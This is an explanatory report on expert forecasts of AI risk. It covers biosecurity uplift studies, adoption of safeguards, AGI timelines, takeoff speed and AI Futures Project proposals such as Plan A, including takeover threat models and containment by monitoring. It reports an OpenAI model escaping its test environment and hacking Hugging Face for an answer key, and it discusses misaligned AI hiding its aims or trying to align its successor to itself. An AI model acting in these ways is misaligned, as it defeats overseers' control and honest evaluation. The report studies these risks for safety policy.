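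| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results wasn't statistically significant. Every group overestimated how much the models would help, but the superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off. The samples are small, so this is only modest evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology.

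When the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. If models give novices little practical help, even excellent safeguards will make little difference to the total risk, because they can only remove risk that AI adds.

The experiment tested only models from mid-2025, and the forecasters expected later ones to be more useful. If a repeat of the experiment found that 25% of novices with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of those with models succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%, almost the same as the 1.25% in the earlier study's influenza scenario.

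The 1.5% forecast has held up less well. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by April 2025, months before Parry and colleagues ran their survey. If participants had followed the earlier conditional forecast, the new survey's median should have been near 1.5%, but it was 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some participants may also not have known about o3's result. Still, the most likely explanation is that a high test score worries people less once it has happened than it did as a hypothetical. The influenza scenario is a safer basis for judging safeguards because it assumes that novices can make a virus.

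### The 2024 survey of mitigation measures

An older survey covered many more safeguards but produced no probabilities. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) asked 76 experts to assess 27 measures against the large-scale risks covered by the EU's AI Act. The experts specialised in areas such as AI safety, critical infrastructure, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. They rated every measure as technically feasible, with the lowest scoring 91%.

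This kind of answer doesn't show what share of the risk experts expect a measure to remove. An expert who expects it to remove 2% and one who expects 80% can both agree that it is effective. Even if every expert agreed that all 27 measures were effective, the total effect could still be small. The survey is mainly useful for showing that these experts don't see technical difficulty as the obstacle to the measures. It doesn't establish that companies will pay for them or that governments will require them.

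### Will anyone adopt the safeguards?

To turn the biosecurity medians into an overall forecast, someone also has to estimate the chance that companies and governments adopt the safeguards:

P(epidemic) = P(adopted) × 0.4% + P(not adopted) × 1.25%

If AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza and the safeguards are 50% likely to be adopted, the annual risk is 0.83%. The expected reduction is 34%, half of what it would be if adoption were certain (68%). Adoption would have to be at least 88% likely to get the risk below 0.5%.

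The MIT figures are harder to adjust for incomplete adoption because some experts had already allowed for it. One expected biased AI to cause severe harm in some futures even with mitigations, because companies might apply them unevenly or let competitive pressure override them. Others may have assumed every company would comply. Multiplying the MIT reductions by the probability of adoption would therefore count some failures twice.

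The UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have made some progress on DNA screening by putting forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. But guidance is weaker than the legal requirement that the biosecurity experts assumed. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) also describes uneven regulation and an industry spread around the world, which matters because an attacker needs to find only one company that doesn't screen.

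Specialised AI models for biology, such as those that design proteins, have even less protection. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* cites an analysis of more than 1,100 of them, in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. No law requires such safeguards, and where developers do add them, outsiders don't usually test whether they work. The 0.4% figure in the biosecurity study is for language models, so we can infer little from it about the risk from biology models.

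Forecasters also doubt that governments will intervene quickly. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Blocking a release and requiring measures against jailbreaks are different policies, but both depend on a government's willingness to overrule an AI company. Two days after the survey closed, the US suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as a restriction on initial release because the models had already been released.

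If only some developers adopt a safeguard, the risk may fall by much less than their share of the industry would suggest. If nine out of ten leading developers prevent jailbreaks and the tenth publishes an equally capable model with no safeguards, a would-be attacker will use the unprotected model. The formula above treats adoption as all or nothing, so it can't represent this case.

Part of the fall to 0.4% may also come from other policies. A government that requires DNA screening probably monitors for outbreaks and stockpiles vaccines too, so a reluctant government that passed only the screening law might get a smaller reduction.

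### Will they still work on stronger models?

A forecast of how well safeguards work also depends on the AI systems they have to contain. Screening software mostly compares DNA orders with databases of sequences from known pathogens. Researchers have used AI to design proteins that resemble dangerous ones in structure but have very different sequences, and some got past the software. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, the software's makers could patch it, and the designs weren't active enough in laboratory tests to be dangerous. But better design tools may produce proteins that are. Kato and colleagues conclude that screening is still essential but no longer enough alone.

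The biosecurity study specified one capability, making influenza, a virus whose sequence is already known to screeners. Its participants didn't estimate how well the same measures would work against AI that could help a novice design something new. The MIT study didn't specify a capability, so each expert's answer depends on how advanced they expected AI to be by 2030. Experts who expected slow progress judged the mitigations against weaker systems than those that may arrive.

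The biosecurity medians illustrate how much this matters. Suppose a stronger generation of models added four times as much annual risk as in the influenza scenario, or 3.8 percentage points. If the safeguards still removed 89% of the added risk, the total annual risk would be about 0.7%. If they removed only half, it would be 2.2%, above the 1.25% that the median expert gave for the weaker models without the extra safeguards.

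## Do experts think the danger is greater if advanced AI comes sooner?

Most people who have forecast this expect the danger to be greater if advanced AI comes sooner, but their estimates of the difference range from a few percentage points to more than fifty. There is little evidence because survey respondents normally estimate when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be separately. Someone who predicts AGI in 2035 and a 20% risk hasn't said what the risk would be if AGI arrived in 2028.

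### The 2022 forecasting thread

Eli Lifland, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, noticed this gap in September 2022. In *Forecasting thread* (2022), posted under the username elifland, he asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk, to consider five periods in which AGI might arrive. For each period, they estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential, if AGI arrived then. By this measure, safeguards are adequate if no such catastrophe happens, even if AI does a lot of lesser damage.

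The table gives Lifland's own answers, which he called exploratory, and the medians calculated from everyone's posted answers.

| AGI arrives | Lifland's chance of this period | Lifland's risk if it does | Contribution to his total | Median risk in the thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 87% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% | 75% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% | 65% |
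| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% | 46% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% | 34% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% | |

The total matches the roughly 50% that Lifland started from. He had reached that figure by adding up the ways things could go well: a 10% chance that alignment turns out to be fairly easy, a 20% chance that researchers solve it mainly through hard technical work, and a 20% chance that they solve it with a lot of help from governments and companies that agree to slow down. He thought that when advanced AI arrives matters little in the first case and most in the second.

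About 40 accounts answered for each period. Daniel Kokotajlo voted twice by mistake, and another person seems to have done the same, but counting each of them once changes no median by more than three points. The median answer falls by 53 points from the earliest period to the latest, while Lifland's own answer falls by 20. Only two respondents thought AGI would be more dangerous after 2060 than before 2025.

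The respondents agreed that AGI would be more dangerous if it came sooner, but their estimates differed widely. For AGI between 2025 and 2030, estimates ranged from 3% to 99%. Katja Grace, who leads a large survey of AI researchers, said 12%, and Kokotajlo said 90%. For AGI after 2060, she said 4% and he said 50%.

The respondents were volunteers from forums with a strong interest in AI risk, so the high medians are poor evidence of what experts in general believe. The trend across periods is slightly better evidence, since general pessimism would affect the answers for every period. But the answers were public, and respondents who gave five estimates in date order may have felt that the numbers should change from one period to the next. Lifland also didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different systems in mind.

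The thread later became a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). Metaculus shows a risk of 28% if AGI arrives in the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. It also shows 50% for both earlier periods, but that could be the default setting, so it is safer to rely only on the later three figures. These are much lower than the thread's medians, but they also fall as the arrival date gets later.

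### How far have the dates moved?

In 2022, Lifland thought there was a 9% chance of AGI before 2030. He and Kokotajlo now work at the AI Futures Project, and in November 2026 they and their co-authors sharply shortened their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

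Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence came from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

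The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved in both directions within a year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported almost no change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the November revision, Lifland moved his median date for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

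Not everyone who follows AI closely has gone as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

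The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave much later dates in its eighth wave of questions, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

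Multiplying the first two of those figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of something more capable before 2028. The panel answered before METR's report came out, which might explain some of the gap. The panel's definition also requires a product on sale and agreement among experts, and both could come well after a company first has such a system internally. Neither point seems enough to explain a difference of more than a decade.

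### Do shorter timelines raise the overall risk?

If a forecaster changes only their expected dates for AGI, the effect on their overall risk estimate depends on how much lower they think the risk is if AGI arrives later. Suppose a forecaster now gives a 60% chance of AGI before 2030, 30% for the 2030s, 7% for 2040–2060 and 3% for later. These weights are invented but broadly resemble the recent updates. The next table applies them to people's 2022 answers.

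| Whose risk for each period | Total with Lifland's 2022 dates | Total with the shorter dates |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 50% | 57% |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | 35% | 47% |
| Median of the thread | 49% | 69% |
| Kokotajlo | 61% | 82% |

Lifland's total changes by only seven points. It would be 60% even if he were certain that AGI would arrive before 2030, and about 50% with the expert panel's much later dates. So two people who share his view of the risks could disagree by twenty years about when AGI will arrive and still be within ten points of each other on the chance of catastrophe. The date makes a much larger difference under Kokotajlo's answers.

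But the calculation changes only the weight given to each period, not the risk. In 2022, a forecaster who imagined AGI in 2027 had to guess how much progress on safety there would be by then. Most of that time has now passed, and people can see what developers did with it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and Mowshowitz hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If safety work has gone worse than a forecaster expected, the forecaster should raise the risk for that period as well as its weight, or lower the risk if the work has gone better. Either revision could easily be larger than the seven points.

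### What the expert panel said about slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute put a related question to the same panel in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. Respondents estimated, for a slow and a rapid scenario, the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Leaving aside a dispute over how the institute worded them, the scenarios roughly correspond to advanced AI arriving later or never, and arriving by 2030.

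| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts estimated that the risk by 2050 or 2100 would be five times as high with rapid progress. In their written comments, experts of all kinds gave much the same reason, that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill as much as a tenth of the world's population. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

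The fivefold increase does not mean that safeguards are five times as likely to fail when AI comes early. In the thread, every answer assumed that AGI arrives. In the panel's slow scenario, very advanced AI may not exist by 2050, and AI that doesn't exist can't kill anyone. Suppose that only such AI could cause a catastrophe on this scale, and that it has a 30% chance of existing by 2050 in the slow scenario. Then the 1% risk works out at 3.3% if it does arrive, compared with 5% in the rapid scenario. That is an increase of half, which looks a lot more like Lifland's gentle slope than a factor of five does. (The 30% is made up. A lower figure would shrink the gap further, and a higher one would widen it.)

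The panel's risk estimates are also far below the thread's. The estimates cover different outcomes, since an AI takeover that leaves most people alive counts as an existential catastrophe but not as a disaster that kills 10% of the population. They also come from different people, which probably matters more.

Experts expected rapid progress to have a smaller effect on ordinary harm. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025. The median expert forecast $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion, or 52% more, with rapid progress. This forecast is useful partly because researchers will be able to check it for one of the two scenarios within about five years, whereas they can't check the others until 2100.

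The panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, an event driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. This question didn't depend on a scenario, and most respondents had in mind cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, which don't require AGI. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035.

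That is 15 years before the median expert's date for AGI. If the panel's dates are right, the world would probably get a serious warning well before the most dangerous systems exist, but those systems could come first if Lifland and colleagues' dates are right. The median expert's figures imply only about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031.

### What AI researchers wanted in 2023

An older survey asked researchers which speed they would prefer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, collected in October 2023. One question asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future:

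| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| The current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress than slower progress. But the question covers the benefits of AI as well as the dangers, so a researcher who thinks faster progress is riskier might still want it because of the diseases it could cure. Respondents also had to assume that any change in speed would affect every project equally, which rules out the case where only careful developers slow down. The "current speed" in the question was the speed of progress in 2023.

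Between the 2022 and 2023 waves of the same survey, the date by which researchers gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. In both waves, researchers also estimated how likely an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, would be once such machines existed. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. If researchers thought earlier arrival was much more dangerous, those estimates should have risen. The comparison is loose, because Grace and colleagues drew the second sample from more conferences and much else happened in AI that year, including the launch of ChatGPT. Still, it suggests that most AI researchers don't link earlier arrival to greater danger as strongly as the people in Lifland's thread did.

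### What could extra years buy?

The usual argument that advanced AI would be safer if it came later is that alignment research needs time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) tries to quantify this. Its estimate is based on guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. Under these assumptions, the risk would approach zero after about 50 years.

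We can compare that rate with the estimates in the thread by measuring from the middle of each period to the middle of the next. Lifland's risk estimate falls by about 0.7 points a year between the late 2020s and the 2030s, and by 0.3 points a year between the 2030s and 2040–2060. The thread's median estimates fall by about 1.3 points a year over both intervals. Nobody has measured the true rate, and all of these figures are intuitions.

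The value of an extra year of safety research probably depends on when it comes. Researchers may solve the easy problems first, which would make early years worth more than later ones. But the number of researchers has been growing, and they waste less effort as AGI gets closer because they have a better idea of what kind of system they need to make safe. If these two trends outweigh the first effect, an extra year just before AGI arrives is worth much more than one in the distant past, and the length of the takeoff period could matter more than the arrival date.

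Extra years would also give institutions more time to regulate AI and improve security. The panel's median expert thought it unlikely that a major Western government would restrict an AI release by 2028, so a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would probably arrive before the first such restriction. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself.

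All of this assumes that time can solve the problem. The date matters little if common-sense precautions are enough, or if alignment is so close to impossible that another decade wouldn't help. Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree that the date changes the risk by only a few points. In the thread, Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who is optimistic about alignment, gave a 7% risk for AGI before 2025 and 4% for 2040–2060. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave 92% and 87%. The medians for the same two periods fell much further, from 87% to 46%.

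### Why might sooner be safer?

The most common argument on this side is about hardware. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, even in years when AI research makes little progress. If AGI arrives late, there may be a "hardware overhang", meaning a large stock of cheap, powerful chips ready to run it. Suppose that building AGI takes $10 billion of compute today, and that the price of compute halves every two years. Ten years later, the same project would cost about $310 million, which hundreds of organisations could afford instead of a handful of companies.

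*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists several problems with having more AI developers. More competitors would make racing worse and agreements harder to reach. Small developers may be unable to afford safety teams, and inspectors are less likely to notice them. The paper doesn't conclude that developers should hurry, because that would leave less time for safety research. It favors slowing hardware progress instead, but acknowledges that chipmakers have strong incentives to speed it up.

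More time could also change which developers are in the lead. Lifland wasn't sure whether it would help with his third route to success, which depends on coordination, because the developers in front by then might not care about alignment at all. He guessed that more time was slightly better on balance, since it would probably bring more warning signs. The risk of a change in leaders matters less to someone who thinks today's leading companies are already reckless.

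AGI is also more likely to resemble existing systems if it arrives early. Researchers have spent years learning to train, monitor and test large language models, and much of that work might be useless for a completely different design in 2050.

Finally, an aligned superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, so delaying it could prolong their exposure. The 2022 paper uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to compare this added risk with the benefit of more time for alignment research. Asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar standing risks add only about 0.003 percentage points of existential risk a year, while a year of alignment research might remove one point. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies pose a larger risk, about 8% over the century. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 points a year, about a quarter of even Lifland's lower figure of 0.3 points. This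 argument would favour speed only if the other dangers were concentrated in the next few decades or alignment research were nearly worthless.

The expert panel's answers also give little support to the idea that early AI would prevent many other disasters. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, which leaves about 5% for everything else. With slow progress, AI's risk was 2% and its share of the total was roughly 30%, which implies a total of about 7% and again leaves about 5% for other causes. These remainders are approximate because medians don't strictly add and divide like this. But if experts had expected early AI to prevent many other disasters, the remainder should have been clearly smaller in the rapid scenario.

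### A late date can mean two different things

Kokotajlo was surprised by his own answers for the later periods. In a comment on Lifland's thread, he said he had often told people things would probably be fine if the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra was right about timelines. Her median date for transformative AI was then 2040. But when he imagined AGI arriving in 2042, he still put the risk at 50%.

The two statements are consistent. AGI could arrive in 2042 because it was hard to build, as Cotra expected, or because something delayed it even though it was easy to build. Kokotajlo's example was a frightening accident in 2025 that leads to a 15-year ban, which lasts until North Korea builds AGI. By then hardware is cheap, takeoff is faster, and the developer is among the last anyone would have chosen. Kokotajlo thought short timelines were likely, so when he was told to assume a late date, he assigned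 much of his probability to strange scenarios like that one.

Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 30% if AGI is late because it was hard to build, and 70% if it is late because of an interruption. The first has long timelines and thinks there is a 30% chance that a late arrival would be due to an interruption, so she estimates the risk from late AGI at (70% × 30%) + (30% × 70%) = 42%. The second has short timelines and puts that chance at 60%, so he estimates the risk at (40% × 30%) + (60% × 70%) = 54%. Their estimates differ by 12 points even though they agree on the risk in each case.

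This matters for anyone using these forecasts to decide whether to delay AI on purpose. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Most forecasters gave lower risks for later periods, but those estimates may not apply after such a pause, because many forecasters were probably imagining a world in which AGI was simply hard to build, not one in which its development was interrupted. However, an interruption doesn't have to end the way Kokotajlo's example does. A pause that includes the main rivals and limits the build-up of chips would remove two of his reasons for expecting a late arrival to be dangerous. The thread has no separate forecast for that case.

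## How much does a slower takeoff change the odds?

Eli Lifland's 2022 estimate of the risk from AGI was 20 percentage points lower for the latest arrival date than for the earliest. His recent estimates vary much more with the length of the takeoff. If companies race at nearly full speed from early 2029, he expects a takeoff of about a year and puts the chance of an AI takeover at 75%. If the US and China agree to slow down instead, he expects the takeoff to last about six years and puts the chance at 28%. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for company executives, reports both takeover estimates from a policy comparison Lifland wrote for the AI Futures Project.

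Those two futures differ in more than speed. In the slower one, outsiders can see how companies train their models, and thousands of times as much labour goes into safety research. A third case suggests that such differences matter a lot. If the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, Lifland expects a takeoff of about 1.1 years and a 60% chance of takeover. That chance is 15 points lower than in the faster future, and the extra five weeks of takeoff can't explain the drop. He has very little confidence in the precise numbers.

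### Why a few months could matter more than the date

The AI Futures Project has sketched how an unrestrained race might go. In this scenario, AI automates coding in early 2030, and research on AI software runs at five times its 2026 speed. It reaches 25 times the 2026 speed by the middle of the year, 250 times and then 2,000 times late in the year, and 10,000 times in early 2031. At 25 times, a month contains about two years of research at the 2026 pace. At 250 times, if developers took three weeks to investigate a suspicious model while their AI systems carried on working, about 14 years' worth of progress would go by.

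In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a few months probably wouldn't be enough to make such systems safe. Developers can learn from failures they see and try to prevent a repeat, as OpenAI can after one of its models broke out of its test environment in 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. But a capable system with the wrong aims might hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers would get no warning. The design may also change several times on the way to superintelligence, and any change could break the safety methods that worked before. If developers have to stop and redo their work a few times, the delays add up to more than a few months.

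Researchers also waste less effort as AGI gets closer, and late in a takeoff they can get help from AI that is nearly as capable as the systems they worry about. This is a large part of the case for caring more about takeoff speed than about when AGI arrives. That case is much weaker for anyone who doubts that automation would speed up research dramatically, or thinks the AI helpers would be untrustworthy by then.

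### The 75% and 40% example

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, gives an example of what regulation might achieve. In this example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of AI takeover. With regulation based on safety cases, the risk falls to around 40% while the US stays ahead of China. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example", not as a forecast, and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The 75% happens to match Lifland's estimate for a race.

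Under this regime, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company's work causes a takeover over some future period. The government would set a limit on that risk. A company could stay under the limit by slowing down, but it could also withdraw a model that it had caught trying to align the next model to itself, or use a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow. So a slower takeoff accounts for only part of the fall from 75% to 40%.

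Dividing 40% by the number of months doesn't give the right monthly limit, because a takeover can only happen in a given month if it hasn't happened already. If the risk is 5% a month for 18 months, adding the monthly risks gives 90%. But the chance of getting through all 18 months is 0.95^18, or about 40%, so the overall risk is about 60%.

There is a convenient shortcut when the monthly risks are small. Add up the hazard rates for every month, call the total H, and use

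P(takeover) = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. In the 5% example, H is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, and the formula gives 59%, very close to the exact answer. Running it backwards gives H = −ln(1 − P), where ln is the natural logarithm:

- For a 75% risk, H = −ln(0.25) ≈ 1.39.
- For a 40% risk, H = −ln(0.60) ≈ 0.51.

The probability falls by a little under half, but the regime has to remove 63% of the hazard, H, to get the risk down to 40%. To reduce the risk further to 10%, it would have to remove four-fifths of the remaining hazard, cutting H to about 0.11.

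The AI Futures Project assumes that three companies are at the frontier. Spreading 0.51 over three companies and 18 months gives 0.51 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.0095, or just under 1% per company per month, which matches the group's figure of "roughly 1%". The same calculation for the unregulated takeoff, an all-out race, gives 1.39 ÷ 54, or about 2.6%. On these numbers, the two takeoffs differ only in this monthly risk, so assessors would need to be able to tell a company running a 1% risk from one running a 2.6% risk. It isn't clear that anyone can do this. METR gave no numerical estimates when it assessed the risks at leading companies.

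### What happens to the monthly limit if takeoff takes longer?

The 1% figure holds only if the takeoff still lasts about 18 months, and regulation would probably lengthen it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US has about a year of lead time, which American companies might be able to use to stretch the takeoff to about 30 months. The table shows how that would change the odds, still with three companies.

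| Length of takeoff | Monthly risk per company for a 40% total | Total risk at 1% per company per month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4% | 30% |
| 18 months | 0.95% | 42% |
| 30 months | 0.57% | 59% |
| 6 years | 0.24% | 88% |

If a regulator enforced a fixed limit of 1% a month and also stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the total risk could reach nearly 60%. The limit has to fall as the takeoff gets longer, but it can vary from month to month. The early months may be safer than the late ones, so an average of 0.95% could come from nine months at 0.4% followed by nine at 1.5%. The AI Futures Project also notes that the limit can vary, and would set the maximum above the average.

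Adding up the hazards of three companies also assumes that they fail independently. If all three used the same flawed safety methods, they might lose control in the same month. If their failures always happened together, three companies would be no more dangerous than one, and each could run a risk of 2.8% a month without pushing the total above 40%.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is easy and a takeover can't happen, and an 80% chance that it is hard and the risk at full speed is 94%. The overall risk is 75%, as before. If regulation cuts the hazard in the hard case by the same 63%, the risk in that case falls to 64% and the overall risk falls to 51%, rather than 40%. Regulation achieves less here because all the risk is in the hard case, where it starts so high that removing most of the hazard still leaves a lot of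 risk.

### Does slowing down help with every kind of risk?

Some risk builds up with each gain in capability, and some builds up with time. Each more capable system that developers train may have aims their tests don't detect, whether it follows the last one by a month or a year. And in any month, even if capabilities haven't changed, a spy could steal a model, a secret project could catch up or an agreement between governments could collapse.

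A slower takeoff spreads out capability gains but doesn't by itself make any of them safer. It helps if people use the time between gains to test, understand and fix their systems, but it also adds to the risk that accumulates over time.

Suppose that a takeoff consists of ten large gains in capability. At full speed, over 18 months, each gain adds 0.12 to H. Every month adds another 0.01 in total, across all companies. H is then 1.2 + 0.18 = 1.38, which gives the familiar 75%. The next table stretches this takeoff under two assumptions. In the first, extra time makes each gain proportionally safer, so twice the time means half the risk per gain. In the second, developers waste the extra time. (All of these inputs are invented.)

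| Length of takeoff | Total risk if the time is well used | Total risk if the time is wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 3 years | 62% | 79% |
| 4 years | 61% | 81% |
| 10 years | 75% | 91% |

Even when developers use the time well, slowing the takeoff beyond about four years brings no further benefit, and a ten-year takeoff is as dangerous as the original one. Over ten years, each gain is quite safe, but the added time-based risk offsets the reduction from slowing down. The best length depends on the monthly risk. If it were 0.001 instead of 0.01, a ten-year takeoff would have a total risk of only 26%.

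The AI Futures Project has played about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people act as governments, companies and AI systems, and a few of them resemble the right-hand column. Around ten began with the US and China interested in a slowdown, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these went much better on average than the rest. In roughly two games, though, the players limited the amount of compute without making research transparent. Few people could work with the AI systems, so alignment research made little progress. A new US administration then removed the limits, companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. These games show how a slowdown could last for years and achieve very little, but they are weak evidence about the real world, partly because the person playing the AI decides whether it is aligned.

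The odds also depend on how developers improve AI. Kokotajlo thinks most of the misalignment risk comes from changes in kind, such as AI systems inventing a new way of building AI, and that making existing designs bigger adds only slightly to the danger. If he is right, a government could reduce the risk by steering developers away from new designs, even if capabilities rose just as quickly.

The timing of a slowdown matters for similar reasons. According to the AI Futures Project, a fixed limit on the share of compute that companies use for research would add most of its extra time early in the takeoff, when the systems are weaker and the time is less valuable. One of the group's alternatives is to let companies use AI for research only if that AI finished training at least nine months earlier. In the group's modelling, this rule allows faster progress at first and slower progress later.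 It would also have the most effect if takeoff is fast, and little downside if it isn't. However, if a slowdown is left until the late stages, officials might not recognise those stages in time.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project's most ambitious proposal for a slow takeoff is *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026. It describes how the US and China could agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, in a world where companies would otherwise have fully automated AI research in 2030. Thomas Larsen led the project, and his five co-authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. They present the agreement as a recommendation and its effects as predictions.

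In the scenario, the US proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Neither trusts the other, so the deal relies on verification. Owners of large data centres and makers of AI chips declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training stops for a time, although companies can still run their existing models. Research restarts in 2030 under four principles:

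- Developers slow down whenever they need more time to be confident that the next step is safe.
- Companies publish almost all of their AI research, including how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so no single company or government controls the most capable AI.
- Each country can destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down.

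The last principle addresses a danger that the slowdown creates. Chips would keep accumulating while the deal lasted, so if it collapsed, companies might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, and the takeoff would be faster than the one they had avoided. In the scenario, the US therefore builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country could destroy its rival's data centres without attacking the rival's homeland.

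In the scenario described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, AI reaches the level of top human experts in every field in 2035, and developers pause there. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that they stop at that level because they wouldn't have to assume the systems were aligned. They would keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and have AI from other companies and countries monitor them. He doesn't think these safeguards would contain a superintelligence, but they might contain expert-level systems long enough for vast numbers of them to work on alignment, with people checking the results. In 2040, once developers trust their AI systems enough, they resume work towards superintelligence.

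### How likely is Plan A, and how safe would it be?

When the scenario came out, its authors gave a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A would happen. By October, according to Hamamoto, their individual estimates ranged from 3% to 15%. Kokotajlo had changed his estimate soon after the launch, and he discussed his reasons on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. He recommends the plan anyway because he thinks the alternatives are worse. If the race continues, he thinks loss of control is more likely than not. Plan A's published estimates of the chance of an AI takeover under the plan are higher, at 19–30%. It isn't obvious why, since a takeover would presumably count as a catastrophe. Kokotajlo may have been assuming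 that governments carried out the plan well, or he may have changed his mind.

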